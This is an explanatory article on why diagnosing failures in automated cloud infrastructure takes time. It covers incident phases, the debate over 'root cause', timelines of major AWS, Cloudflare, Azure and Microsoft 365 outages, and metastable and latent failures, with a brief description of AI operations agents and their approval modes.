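# Why finding the cause of a failure in automated infrastructure can take hours

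## What happens between a failure and its repair?

Most large online services run on cloud infrastructure, which consists of thousands of computers in data centers that companies rent from providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. A single web page may depend on dozens of separate programs, known as services, which call one another over a network. Software does most of the routine work of starting, updating and connecting them. An incident is a period in which a service fails or degrades and a company calls people in to respond. The engineers who work on an incident during it are its responders. Some incidents end in minutes, but others last many hours, and responders can spend much of that time working out which component or recent change is responsible.

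### A failure in an online shop

Suppose a customer presses "Pay" in an online shop. The request reaches a gateway, which passes it to a checkout service. The checkout service takes a database connection from a pool of 50, queries a separate stock service to check whether the goods are available, writes the order and returns the connection.

The checkout code contains a mistake. If stock takes too long to respond, checkout times out and retries without returning the connection it was holding. This has caused no trouble for two years, because stock nearly always responds within a tenth of a second and the weekly update restarts every server with a full pool. Engineers call this a latent defect, a fault that stays harmless until particular conditions occur together.

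At 13:40 one Friday, an engineer shortens the checkout service's timeout for calls to the stock service from two seconds to 0.3 seconds, hoping to keep pages fast. A sale begins at 14:00, and the load slows the stock service. More and more calls time out, and each timeout uses up a connection. By 14:06 the first servers have no connections left, and customers see an error page.

The error page is the symptom, the problem that users or monitors observe. The lost connection is the fault, the defect that produces the symptom. Either the new time limit or the sale could be considered the trigger, the event that activates the fault.

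Responders see none of this directly. They see telemetry, the data that a system emits about itself, which comes in three main forms. Here is one line of each from the shop:

```text
metric   14:11      checkout error rate = 7.2%
log      14:11:08   ERROR checkout-17: no free database connection after 5 s
trace    request 8f3a: gateway 0.52 s > checkout 0.50 s > stock 0.30 s (timed out), stock 0.15 s (ok)
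```

OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer*, from a project that provides software for collecting such data, defines a metric as numeric data aggregated over a period. Metrics are good for raising alarms, but 7.2% comes with no explanation. A log is a timestamped message from one component, and as OpenTelemetry warns, it usually lacks context such as where the call came from. The log line above points to the database, which is perfectly healthy. A trace records the path of a single request through the services, with a timing for each step. Only the trace contains the slow call to stock, and it belongs to a request that succeeded: the failed ones never got a connection, so they never reached stock at all. A responder who looks only at failures will miss it. (How far anyone can work out a system's internal state from what it emits is its observability.)

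### The incident clock

At 14:11 the error rate crosses a threshold and an alarm pages the engineer on call. By 14:19 she is at her laptop with a colleague who looks after the database, because the logs point to it. They spend 15 minutes on it and find nothing. At 14:34, still without a cause, they switch on a waiting room that admits half of the shoppers. Stock speeds up again and the errors fade. At 14:52 she finds the timed-out calls and matches them to the 13:40 change, and at 14:58 she rolls the configuration back to its earlier version. The last delayed order confirmations go out at 16:10. A programmer fixes the leak itself on Tuesday.

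| Phase | What it covers | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | From the first harm until an operator can see it | 14:06–14:11 |
| Assembling responders | Until suitable engineers are at work | 14:11–14:19 |
| Localization | Narrowing the failure down to a component or change | 14:19–14:52 |
| Mitigation | Any action that reduces or ends the harm | 14:34 and 14:58 |
| Recovery | The return of all affected services to normal | 14:34–16:10 |

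The phases overlap, and mitigation began 18 minutes before localization ended. It also came before diagnosis, which means localizing the failure and understanding its mechanism well enough to choose a remedy. *CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well language models explain cloud incidents, describes a standard lifecycle of detection, triage, diagnosis and mitigation, in which engineers choose the mitigation based on the cause they have found. Practice is often less orderly. Google's *Postmortem Culture* describes an engineer who pushed out a release that unexpectedly took down a critical service, then immediately rolled it back. The outage lasted four minutes. He didn't need to understand how the release had caused the outage before rolling it back, because he knew what he had just changed.

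Companies time these phases but divide them differently. In O'Reilly's *Using Incident Metrics to Improve SRE at Scale*, a Microsoft Azure team defines time to mitigate as the sum of time to detect, time to engage and time to fix. The measurement starts when the problem first affects customers, even if no monitor has detected it. The team found that detection took ten times as long when customers discovered an outage before the monitoring did. Time to fix includes both the search for the cause and the minutes spent carrying out the chosen remedy, so the search is not measured separately.

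"Time to repair" can refer to several different intervals. The phrase comes from manufacturing, where, as Dark Reading's *Why mean time to repair no longer serves* explains, it measured how long people took to mend a broken physical part. A part is either mended or it isn't, but the shop's repair took 28 minutes if measured to the waiting room, 52 to the rollback, a little over two hours to full recovery and four days to the corrected code. *Incident Metrics*, a current handbook page from the software company GitLab, uses MTTR for the median time from first customer impact to mitigation, with a target of under 30 minutes. The shop would meet that target with the cause still unknown. An older GitLab visual guide of the same title separated mitigation from recovery and noted that a mitigated system may still be degraded. The averages are unreliable even when the definition is fixed. *Incident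 Metrics in SRE*, Davidovič's Google study based on simulation and statistical analysis, concludes that mean times to recovery and to mitigation are poorly suited to judging trends or making decisions.

### What the automation is doing meanwhile

Software starts all of the shop's servers. An autoscaler adds checkout servers when traffic rises and removes them when it falls. A load balancer, the program that spreads requests across servers, sends each one a small test request every few seconds. If a server fails several of these health checks in a row, the automation cuts it off from customers and starts a replacement. Failover moves work from a failed database or data center to a standby copy. Deployment software installs a new version on a few machines, monitors the error rate, and then either continues the installation or restores the old version. Other software updates the records in the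 domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory, that translate names into the numeric addresses of machines. If a record is wrong or missing, customers can't reach a server that is otherwise working.

All of this helps on an ordinary day, but on the Friday of the sale it also makes the cause harder to find. Each replacement server starts with 50 new connections, works for a few minutes and then fails like the one before it, so the error rate rises and falls for no obvious reason. Replacing a failed server also removes the evidence it held.

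Most of these actions, such as adding capacity or redirecting traffic, go through the control plane, the systems that configure and manage infrastructure. The data plane carries user traffic. According to AWS's *Control planes and data planes*, launching one server involves finding a physical machine with room, allocating network interfaces, preparing storage, generating credentials and adding security rules, among other tasks. A server that is already running needs none of these steps. Control planes have more components than data planes and are statistically more likely to fail. AWS's *Rely on the data plane and not the control plane during recovery* (2022) therefore advises customers to use health checks in AWS's DNS service to route traffic away from unhealthy servers, and to avoid recovery plans that require someone to edit the routing policy during an incident.

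Ordinary automation follows fixed rules, so the same condition produces the same action. An operations agent is an AI system that investigates or changes running infrastructure through tools, and its action depends on what it finds. Microsoft's *Execute mitigations*, part of the Azure SRE Agent documentation, contrasts the agent with scripts in this way. The same symptom might lead to a restart in one case and to extra capacity in another. In Microsoft's worked example, an alarm at 3:47 a.m. reports high memory use in an application. The agent finds memory at 94% after a two-hour climb, sees no recent deployment, retrieves a past incident in which a restart helped, and proposes another restart. An engineer approves, memory drops to 42%, and the agent reports the incident resolved. The restart mitigated the failure without diagnosing it, since nobody has learned why memory was climbing, and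 it may well climb again.

Other large providers have similar systems. AWS says its Ops Agent starts investigating as soon as an alert arrives, correlates telemetry with code and deployment data, and draws up a mitigation plan. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, details how Google's AI Operator investigates, acts, waits for a set period, and investigates again if the alert has not cleared. It acts alone on minor incidents but needs a person's approval for critical operations. Microsoft's customers choose between a "review" mode, in which the agent asks before it changes infrastructure, and an "autonomous" mode. Microsoft's *Run Modes* recommends review mode for production incidents but lists autonomous mode as the default for incident response plans. An overseer, the person with authority to stop or change such operations, would benefit from checking which mode is on.

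### The postmortem and the dispute over "root cause"

After the sale, the shop's on-call engineer writes a postmortem, an account of the incident. At Google, a postmortem covers the impact, what responders did, the root cause or causes, and follow-up work to prevent a repeat. Teams decide in advance which events require one, such as data loss or downtime beyond some threshold, and senior engineers review the draft. Google wants its postmortems to be "blameless", which means the writers assume that everyone acted in good faith on the information they had, because people who fear punishment keep problems to themselves.

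The public sees few of these documents. AWS promises a public summary only for events with broad and significant customer impact, and has listed 18 since April 2011. Many of the reports that Tran and colleagues collected from other providers contained little more than a statement that the problem was over. In the usable ones, the cause was often implicit or loosely defined, so two people marked up each report by hand. Their agreement on the summary, cause and mitigation was about 0.9 for Azure and Google reports but only about 0.63 for GitHub and Atlassian reports, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Studies based on public reports rely on the operators' own accounts, mostly of incidents serious enough to publish.

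Some of the difficulty lies in the idea of a root cause, which the physician Richard Cook rejects in *How Complex Systems Fail*, a short essay on patient safety. He argues that complex systems have many layers of defense that stop most single failures, so an accident requires several small failures to combine, each necessary but none sufficient alone. Such flaws are always present, in changing combinations, because each seems too minor to be worth removing. Nobody can therefore isolate a single cause, and Cook thinks people who name one are satisfying a social need to blame something specific. Hindsight makes this worse, because the warning signs seem far more obvious to an observer who knows the outcome than they were at the time. Cook also argues that fixing the last event in the chain does little good, because that exact combination was unlikely to recur anyway and the fix adds complexity.

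The shop fits this account well, because customers could have paid if any one of the leak, the new time limit or the sale had been absent. Web engineers recognized their own systems in the essay early on. Kitchen Soap's *How Complex Systems Fail* (2009), a post on the engineer John Allspaw's blog, called it required reading for the industry. In February 2012 Allspaw wrote in Kitchen Soap's *Each necessary, but only jointly sufficient* that "there is no root cause", but conceded that engineers want one because they like to reduce a complex problem to something they can work on. *Tales from the VOID* (Nash, 2022), a talk based on nearly 2,000 public incident reports, adds that root cause analysis can make people less willing to admit mistakes. Google's handbook, *Site Reliability Engineering, 2nd Edition* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2026), discusses major outages in which no single component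 fails.

Yet people still use the term “root cause,” with some justification. Lorin Hochstein, a software engineer and persistent critic of root cause analysis, argues in Surfing Complexity's *Making peace with “root cause” during anomaly response* (2020) that the term is useful shorthand for responders during an incident, much like the jargon anesthesiologists use. His later critique of the method, Surfing Complexity's *Not causal chains, but interactions and adaptations* (2025), acknowledges that the official British guide he is criticizing allows for more than one cause. Google's standard postmortem template has separate entries for trigger and root cause. Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis*, which covers a sample of thousands of its postmortems from 2010 to 2017, attributes 37% of triggers to new program versions and 31% to configuration changes, but the largest root-cause category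 is faulty software, at 41%. Someone who recorded only the trigger would therefore blame the release process for many bugs that already existed.

Cook seems right about the logic, but some contributors are more useful to a responder than others. The shop won't cancel its sale and the leak takes days to repair, but someone can restore the time limit in a minute. During an incident, "root cause" mostly means a contributor that someone can change quickly, and finding one is enough to get customers paying again. The label becomes harmful if the postmortem then treats it as the whole explanation. A shop that records "bad timeout setting" and adds an approval step for timeouts still has the leak, which will cause another failure on some other slow afternoon.

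## How long does diagnosis take in published outages?

In seven large outages between June 2025 and November 2026, engineers took from about ten minutes to more than six hours to identify the cause, where that time has been published. Finding the cause early did not guarantee a short outage. Google and AWS each identified the cause in under an hour, but their customers waited many hours for full service to return.

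The companies that had the outages reported most of the times below. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) covers a failure that began in its DynamoDB database service in Northern Virginia. Prince (2025), who heads Cloudflare, gives a timeline in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*. Cloudflare carries traffic for other companies' websites. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) reviews two incidents from September 2026. One affected Azure OpenAI and other AI services in the Sweden Central region, and the other affected Azure's networking gateways, which among other things connect customers' own networks to the cloud.

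The remaining rows rely partly on secondary sources. Petri's *Microsoft*, a news article, summarizes the company's preliminary review of a network failure in Azure's West US region. The times for Microsoft 365, which includes Outlook and Teams, come from 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026), a consultancy's summary of the final report, and from Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), which covers the preliminary report. Willison (2025), a developer's blog post, quotes the part of Google's report that dates the trigger.

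| Outage | Impact began | Detection | Cause identified | Mitigation | Full recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, June 12, 2025 | About 10:45 PDT (trigger) | – | About 10 min | – | Many hours |
| AWS, October 19–20, 2025 | 23:48 PDT | – | 38 or 50 min | 1 h 27 min (partial); 2 h 37 min (main) | 14 h 32 min |
| Cloudflare, November 18, 2025 | 11:28 UTC | 3 min | 2 h 9 min or 2 h 56 min | 1 h 37 min (partial); 3 h 2 min (main) | 5 h 38 min |
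| Azure West US, July 23, 2026 | 14:44 UTC | – | Under 3 h 42 min | 3 h 42 min (largely restored) | 4 h 57 min |
| Azure OpenAI, Sweden Central, September 29, 2026 | 10:03 UTC | 14 min | 6 h 27 min (trigger) | 5 h 37 min | 5 h 55 min |
| Azure gateways, September 30, 2026 | 20:30 UTC | 13 min | 3 h 25 min | 4 h 45 min (rollback began) | 5 h 45 min |
| Microsoft 365, November 12, 2026 | 16:20 UTC | About 10 min | Under 15 h | 15 h (fix began to roll out) | 23 h 50 min |

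All the durations count from the start of the impact. A dash marks a time that these accounts do not give.

Detection explains little of the delay. Cloudflare's tests and Azure's monitoring picked up the trouble within 14 minutes, and Microsoft 365 took about 10 minutes, counting from the official start of the impact. The count could start much earlier. According to The Straits Times' *Microsoft bug undetected since July triggered worldwide outage* (2026), servers had already been failing here and there for about 15 hours, and Microsoft had little idea that a bigger problem was coming. In Google's outage, the passage that Willison quotes dates the faulty code to May 29, two weeks before a policy change activated it. When a defect is latent, someone has to decide when the incident began, and every duration in the table depends on that decision.

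### What counts as identifying the cause

The figures in the fourth column are less precise than they look. AWS's summary says its engineers had traced the outage to DynamoDB's DNS records by 12:38 a.m., while a shorter statement on Amazon's corporate website says they had done so by 12:26. Because both accounts say "by", they can both be true, and the engineers may have known even earlier. The 12-minute difference is about a quarter of the search time.

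Cloudflare's timeline has a wider gap. At 13:37, according to the timeline, engineers were confident that a configuration file had triggered the incident and were working to restore an older version. At 14:24, they identified a module as the source of the errors and a bad configuration file as the reason. Another entry for that minute records a successful test of the old file. The engineers most likely had a strong suspicion at 13:37 and confirmation at 14:24. In that case, they took a little over two hours to reach the suspicion and nearly three to confirm it, and they were right to start preparing the fix before they had confirmation. The start time is also uncertain, because Prince dates the first significant failures to 11:20 in the text and to 11:28 in the timeline.

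The companies also mean different things by "cause". At 12:38, AWS's engineers had located the fault in the DNS records. The summary explains that two automated processes had collided and left a record empty, but it gives no time for that discovery. For Sweden Central, the 16:30 entry refers to the trigger, a software deployment that had begun almost seven hours earlier. Service had recovered 32 minutes before anyone connected the deployment to the failures. The engineers had stopped the failures at 15:40 by changing an automated health check, so they understood part of the mechanism before they knew the trigger. The diagnosis behind that fix therefore took at most 5 hours 37 minutes.

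A wave of updates and an earlier change both contributed to the Azure gateway incident. The updates raised the number of requests, and the earlier change made each request slower to process. Engineers paused the updates at 21:45, 75 minutes into the incident, but did not link the slow processing to the earlier change until 23:55. The table gives the later time because engineers could not choose the remedy that worked until then, but a writer who wanted to show a quick response could justify using the earlier one.

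The share of an outage spent on diagnosis depends on these choices. Diagnosis took 6% of the time to full recovery at AWS, 38% or 52% at Cloudflare and 59% for the Azure gateways. As a share of the time to the main mitigation, it took 32% at AWS, 71% or 97% at Cloudflare and 72% for the gateways. The second set is a better guide to how much time faster diagnosis could have directly saved customers, because it leaves out the hours of cleanup that follow mitigation. Three outages are far too few for a general estimate.

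### One outage can require several diagnoses

The figure for AWS is misleadingly low for another reason. Restoring the DNS records at 2:25 a.m. ended the database failure but exposed a second problem. The system that manages the physical servers that host customers' virtual machines had fallen too far behind to catch up. AWS had no established procedure for this, and its engineers tried several remedies until, at 4:14 a.m., they found that limiting incoming work and restarting selected machines worked.

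A third problem began at 5:30, when load balancers started dropping connections because health checks were failing on healthy machines. Monitoring detected this at 6:52, and at 9:36 engineers switched off the automatic failover that was making it worse. Finding the first problem, a DNS fault, had taken 50 minutes at most. The second problem took nearly two hours to get under control, and the third took another two and three-quarter hours after detection. AWS doesn't say how much of that time went on diagnosis and how much on deciding what was safe to do. A tool that found the DNS fault instantly would still have left engineers with the two later problems to solve.

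The published time for the Microsoft 365 outage also includes work other than diagnosis. The Straits Times reports that Microsoft spent 15 hours identifying a fix and starting to roll it out, but gives no separate time for finding the cause. Microsoft spent part of those 15 hours trying to roll back recent updates, which had no effect because the bug dated from July. Engineers also had to write an update that returned the affected Windows code to its earlier behavior, because Microsoft's normal tools could not quickly undo a change that old, according to Constantin (2026) in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*. Fifteen hours is therefore an upper limit on the diagnosis, which may have taken much less time. The diagnosis time for the West US outage is also uncertain, because the only firm limit is when Microsoft had largely restored the network. Petri reports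 that engineers traced the failure to recent maintenance and then began to reverse it, but gives no time for either step.

Even a known cause can take a while to remove. After the 23:55 finding, the Azure gateway team took 80 minutes to begin the rollback. It started in one region, checked the result there and finished everywhere an hour later. That is slow for customers, but a company has good reason to be careful when its last change broke the service.

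Power failures are a useful comparison because their broad cause is usually obvious. On October 19, 2026, Pacific time, a London data center lost its main electricity supply. Google Cloud (2026) says its engineers received an alert four minutes after the servers went down, and power returned to the data halls 76 minutes after the alert. The main impact still lasted 6 hours and 8 minutes, because storage devices that had lost power without warning had to recover first, and responders chose not to restart services that would have made this harder. Azure's West US 2 region had a similar outage in January 2026. CRN's *Microsoft 365 Nine-Hour-Plus Outage* reports that Microsoft recovered the computing and storage equipment about two hours after a power interruption, but some virtual machines had problems for another five and a half hours.

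The London failure did, however, involve a diagnostic problem that staff had only minutes to solve. The backup generators had not started because their controller detected voltage on a second supply line that was disconnected for repairs, so it treated the site as powered. Batteries could carry the load for about five minutes. Staff tried to transfer the load remotely, but the same false reading blocked the attempt. They switched to a standby supply instead, and by the time its power arrived the servers had been down for 54 minutes. Five extra minutes of confusion at the wrong moment can therefore lead to hours of downtime. Google has since rewritten the emergency procedure to include manual steps that staff can complete while the batteries last, and on-site staff practice it twice per shift.

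### Ordinary incidents and misleading averages

Major outages are a small part of what responders deal with. In *Automatic Root Cause Analysis via Large Language Models for Cloud Incidents*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2024) studied a year of incidents in a Microsoft email service that delivers more than 150 billion messages a day. Experienced on-call engineers sorted the incidents by characteristics, source and impact. The study's ten example categories include 27 incidents in which a machine ran out of network ports, 15 caused by faulty code and two caused by a full disk. Incidents with the same or a similar cause often recurred within a short period.

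Many searches should be short because failures repeat, and a responder who saw the same failure last week knows where to look first. Repetition won't always help, since Chen and colleagues describe diagnosis as several rounds of communication among engineers, and in the port incidents the first alert showed only a failed connection, with no hint of the real problem. The counts suggest that the typical incident is far more routine than anything in the table, but they measure only how often each kind of failure occurs, and a frequent failure may still be slow to diagnose.

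According to the VOID, the collection of public incident reports that Nash's talk drew on, a year's incidents should not be summarized by an average duration such as mean time to repair. Most incidents are short and a few are extremely long, so the long ones dominate the mean. Duration is also a weak indicator of how serious an incident was or how well people handled it.

Suppose a team has ten incidents in a month, lasting 8, 12, 15, 18, 22, 25, 30, 40, 50 and 780 minutes. The mean is 100 minutes, which isn't close to any of them, and the median is 23.5 minutes. The next month, the team has the same nine short incidents, but by luck the tenth lasts 30 minutes instead of 780. The mean falls by 75%, to 25 minutes, although the team hasn't become any better at the work. If better tools had instead halved the length of the nine short incidents and the long one had still lasted 780 minutes, the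 mean would have fallen only to 89 minutes, and a manager could easily have dismissed a real improvement as noise.

The outages in the table follow the same pattern. For the six with exact recovery times, the mean is about 10 hours, though four of them ended in under six hours. The mean also depends on which time counts as the end of an outage. AWS says its event ended at 2:20 p.m. on October 20, but some clusters of its Redshift data warehouse stayed unavailable until 4:05 the next morning. The impact on Microsoft 365 customers ended at 16:10 UTC on November 13, but Microsoft did not declare the incident resolved until 04:15 on November 14. Using the later time for both outages raises the mean to more than 14 hours but leaves the median at 5 hours 50 minutes.

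Companies that still track durations have found partial answers to this. GitLab sets a target for the median, which one extreme incident can't distort, and the Azure team times each stage separately, so the total doesn't hide a change in one stage. Both methods help, especially when a team has many similar incidents. But the median doesn't show how long the longest incidents lasted. In the first month of the example, the 13-hour incident accounts for 78% of all the downtime, yet the median would be the same if that incident had lasted an hour. A team that wants to know whether it is getting faster at diagnosis should probably time the search for the cause separately, compare similar incidents, and read the longest ones individually.

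### Which outages the public hears about

The table covers only failures bad enough to need a public explanation, and other incidents can be much shorter. *Microsoft 365 services degraded* (2026), a notice on Missouri S&T's university status page, describes another Microsoft incident, which lasted 27 minutes on April 8, 2026. An outside network provider had changed its configuration, and Microsoft identified the problem and rerouted traffic within that time. Incidents like this rarely attract as much attention as the November outage did, so a reader who relies on famous outages will overestimate how long diagnosis typically takes.

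This selection also hides many of the fast diagnoses. An outage usually becomes notable because it lasts, whether the search for the cause was slow, the recovery was slow, or both. Incidents in which both were quick tend to go unreported. Among the outages that remain, those with a fast diagnosis will nearly always have had a slow recovery, as at Google and AWS. The cases in which finding the cause quickly made the most difference are mostly missing from the public record, so those two outages don't show that it makes little difference.

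The companies that write the reports also have reputations to protect, and they choose which events get a time. Some are fairly open about their mistakes. Prince says that Cloudflare's engineers first suspected an attack, and Microsoft lists the attempts in Sweden Central that did not work. For its first 50 minutes, AWS says only that teams began to investigate immediately and then found the source. An outsider can't tell whether those teams made mistakes that the summary leaves out. AWS also mentions "multiple mitigation steps" in the nearly two hours before the 4:14 remedy but describes none of them.

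A company's account of an outage can also change. Constantin reports that Microsoft's preliminary review of the November outage attributed the loss of nearly 14% of the gateway servers' capacity to an unrelated issue the day before. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), the final version, attributes the reduced capacity to planned maintenance. The two descriptions may be compatible if the maintenance went wrong, but they give different impressions of how much was under the company's control. Customers received the preliminary report through Microsoft's administration website, while the public got an abridged version that an executive posted on X.

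Even an honest writer of an outage report has to decide afterwards when the engineers "identified" the cause. During an incident, several people may hold different theories, and the right one may come up early but get no support. The writer, who already knows the answer, can date the discovery to the theory's first mention in the chat log or to the moment the team agreed on it. Using the first mention makes the search look shorter than it felt to the people doing it, and writers seldom state in public timelines which moment they used.

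## Why do symptoms appear far from the fault?

Cloud services call one another, so a fault in one causes errors in the services that depend on it, and then in the services that depend on those. During the AWS outage of October 2025, one empty DNS record led to failures in several services. People who phoned companies that use Amazon Connect, a call-center service, heard busy tones or silence. Some Redshift customers in other parts of the world could not query their data because Redshift looked up their user groups through a system in Northern Virginia. Customers who tried to report a problem could not get into the support site.

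Automated systems can also react to a failure in ways that cause new ones, so following failed calls back through a chain of dependencies may not lead to the original fault. AWS's engineers had found the DNS record within an hour, but the outage continued for more than 13 hours after that, largely because of such reactions.

### How two programs emptied a DNS record

DynamoDB spreads requests across its load balancers using hundreds of thousands of DNS records, too many for people to maintain by hand. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)* describes the two programs that maintain them. The DNS Planner monitors the load balancers and regularly writes a new plan listing the load balancers behind each address and how much traffic each should get. The DNS Enactor copies the plan into Route 53, AWS's DNS service. Three Enactors run independently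 in separate groups of data centers so that updates continue if one fails.

Before an Enactor starts work, it checks once that its plan is newer than the plan already in force. It then goes through the addresses one at a time, and if another Enactor is updating the same address, it waits and retries. The updates normally finish so quickly that one check is enough. On October 19, one Enactor had unusually long delays, for reasons AWS does not give. The plan numbers below are invented, but the order of events comes from AWS.

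| Step | Delayed Enactor | Fast Enactor | Plan behind DynamoDB's main address |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Confirms that plan 100 is newer than plan 99 and starts work | – | 99 |
| 2 | Retries its updates to other addresses | Applies plan 150 to every address | 150 |
| 3 | Reaches the main address and applies plan 100 | Starts to clean up old plans | 100 |
| 4 | – | Deletes plan 100 because it is many versions old | None |

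The delayed Enactor's check was correct at step 1 but out of date by step 3. The clean-up followed its rule in deleting plan 100, which was old, but the rule did not include a check for whether the plan was in use. The deletion removed every numeric address from the record at once.

A new plan should have repaired the record soon afterwards. But without the active plan, the system was in an inconsistent state that prevented all three Enactors from applying any further plan, so engineers had to restore the record by hand. Nothing in AWS's account suggests that the database was broken, and a responder who examined its servers would probably have found them healthy but receiving unusually little traffic.

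### How the repair led to further failures

EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual machines, uses a program called DropletWorkflow Manager to manage its physical servers. The program holds a time-limited lease on each server, which it must renew every few minutes by checking the server's state. This check requires the DynamoDB database. While DynamoDB was unreachable, the leases slowly expired. Virtual machines that were already running kept running, but EC2 does not start new ones on a server without a lease. Customers who requested a machine after DynamoDB came back got an "insufficient capacity" error, although the servers were present and lacked only a lease.

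When DynamoDB returned at 2:25 a.m., the manager tried to renew leases across the whole fleet. There were so many leases that attempts timed out before finishing, and each failed attempt added more work to the queue. AWS calls this congestive collapse, when a system is fully busy but makes no progress. At 4:14, engineers found a remedy, which was to limit incoming requests and do selective restarts. It worked because the restarts emptied the manager's queues, and all the leases were back by 5:28. The limit caused a new symptom, as many customers now got a "request limit exceeded" error.

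New virtual machines also need network settings, which another program, Network Manager, sends out. Network Manager had hours of delayed changes to process, and by 6:21 it was falling behind. Customers could start machines that had no working network connection.

The load balancers were affected next. Their health-check system was putting new machines into service before the network settings had arrived, so a machine could fail one check and be removed from DNS, then pass the next and be put back. This switching overloaded the health-check system and delayed its results, which triggered an automatic failover that took working capacity away from customers. From 7:04, failed health checks also led to the termination of machines that Lambda, AWS's service for running short programs, needed internally. Lambda could not easily replace them because EC2 was still having trouble launching new ones.

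A customer's connection failures at 7 a.m. were therefore several steps removed from the original fault, which engineers had repaired four and a half hours earlier.

### Overload that continues after its trigger has gone

The collapse of the lease system closely resembles what researchers call a metastable failure, though AWS does not use the term. In a metastable failure, a temporary event overloads a system, and the system's response to the overload keeps it overloaded after the event has passed. Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues proposed the concept in *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (2021), after years of operating large systems. They describe such failures as much easier to explain in hindsight than to predict.

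Retries are the usual example. Suppose a server can answer 100 requests a second and 80 new customers arrive each second. The server takes requests from a queue in order. If a customer's app gets no answer within two seconds, it abandons the request and sends another, making at most three attempts. The server has no way to detect abandoned requests, so it processes them too. At noon, new arrivals rise to 150 a second for ten seconds, then return to 80.

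| Seconds after noon | New customers per second | Retries per second | Total requests per second | Queue at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–6 | 150 | 0 | 150 | 300 |
| 6–8 | 150 | 150 | 300 | 700 |
| 8–10 | 150 | 300 | 450 | 1,400 |
| 10–12 | 80 | 300 | 380 | 1,960 |
| 12–14 | 80 | 230 | 310 | 2,380 |
| 14–70 | 80 | 160 | 240 | 10,220 |

After four seconds the queue holds 200 requests, which is two seconds of work. Customers who arrive after that give up before the server reaches them, and the first retries come two seconds later. By the time the surge ends, the queue holds 14 seconds of work. Every answer comes too late, so each of the 80 customers who arrive every second sends three requests, and the server receives 240 requests a second when it can handle only 100. A minute after the surge, the server is running at full capacity and no customer is getting an answer in time. *Formal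 Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) describes the same outcome for a single server, with full queues and almost no useful work long after the original stress has gone. If the surge had lasted only three seconds, the queue would have peaked at 150 requests and cleared within another eight seconds without any retries.

Restarting the server empties the queue, but the customers whose requests it wiped out all try again. Requests still arrive at 240 a second, so the queue is too long again in less than a second and a half. If engineers also limit new customers to 20 a second after the restart, the leftover retries build a queue of at most 160 requests. That is short enough for everyone in it to get an answer, and the server catches up in about four seconds. It can then admit the usual 80 new customers a second. AWS's engineers combined the same two steps at 4:14.

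The mechanism can also lead responders to reject the right theory. Someone who suspects the surge will see that the errors continue after traffic returns to normal, and may reasonably rule it out. Similarly, if engineers reverse a bad configuration change once retries are sustaining the failure, nothing improves, and they may conclude that the change wasn't the cause.

In an earlier DynamoDB outage, on September 20, 2015, a brief network disruption at 2:19 a.m. made many storage servers request the list of data they should hold from an internal metadata service, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts*. Customers' growing use of a new indexing feature over the previous months had made the responses so large that some didn't arrive within the servers' time limit. Servers that didn't get a response stopped serving customers and retried. The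 extra load slowed the metadata service so much that servers unaffected by the network disruption failed too, and within 18 minutes about 55% of customer requests were failing. Engineers tried to add capacity, but the metadata service was too busy to process their commands. They paused requests to it at 5:06, added the capacity, and had mostly restored DynamoDB by 7:10.

Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, counted that outage among 22 metastable failures at 11 organizations. They found most of them by searching hundreds of public incident reports. At least four of AWS's 15 major outages in the preceding decade were metastable. Retries kept more than half of the 22 failures going, and engineers recovered from more than half by cutting the load directly. These proportions are approximate because many reports gave so little detail that the researchers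 had to judge which failures qualified. The proportions also reflect only outages serious enough to be published.

Companies accept the risk because avoiding it is expensive. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a database can handle 300 requests a second. A cache, which keeps copies of common answers, handles 90% of requests, so the company can serve 3,000 a second. If the cache fails, the database receives ten times the load it can handle. The company could avoid this by never serving more than 300 requests a second, but it would give up the extra capacity the cache provides.

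Engineers disagree about how new or complete this explanation is. In a blog post, Brooker (2021) strongly recommends the paper by Bronson and colleagues but thinks it overstates its novelty, since control engineers and operations researchers already knew such problems well. Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, object that "self-sustaining overload" describes the symptom. They locate the fault in a cycle where components destabilize one another as each tries to stabilize itself. In the retry example, the apps retry to get an answer, and the server answers requests to clear its queue, so it spends time answering customers who have left. If it handled first attempts before retries, all 80 new customers a second would get an immediate answer, and nobody would have to turn customers away.

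Their account also covers failures that don't look like overload, such as one on a gaming platform where the number of active servers kept rising and falling. AWS's health checks repeatedly removed machines and put them back, which looks like a similar cycle, although AWS says the late network settings started it. A responder may inspect every component in such a cycle and find nothing wrong, because the fault lies in how the components interact.

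### Defects that wait for the right conditions

The Microsoft 365 outage of November 12, 2026 stemmed from a change that Microsoft had made to Windows on its gateway servers in July to fix an earlier problem. These servers pass connections to Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, and to many other services. Microsoft rolled the change out gradually around the world, and it ran for more than three months without visible trouble. But under heavy load it could cause lock contention, in which many processes wait for the same locked resource and the server stops responding. According to Office Watch, the risk was greater on newer servers with many processor cores, and Microsoft had run its load tests on older servers with fewer cores.

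Microsoft's final report says three conditions combined to expose the defect. Planned maintenance had reduced capacity, Teams traffic had moved onto the gateways that Exchange Online used, and North American traffic was at its peak. Microsoft considers even this combination within normal operating limits, and a server without the defect would have handled the traffic. The defective servers had worked for months because the three conditions had not occurred together.

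Once servers began to lock up, the software that protects customers from failed servers made the problem worse by redirecting traffic from those servers to healthy ones, which then locked up too. More than 80% of the gateway servers stopped responding in under two hours. If total traffic had stayed the same and spread evenly, each remaining server would have faced about five times its normal share. Boundaries between regions should have contained the failure, but a separate problem prevented this.

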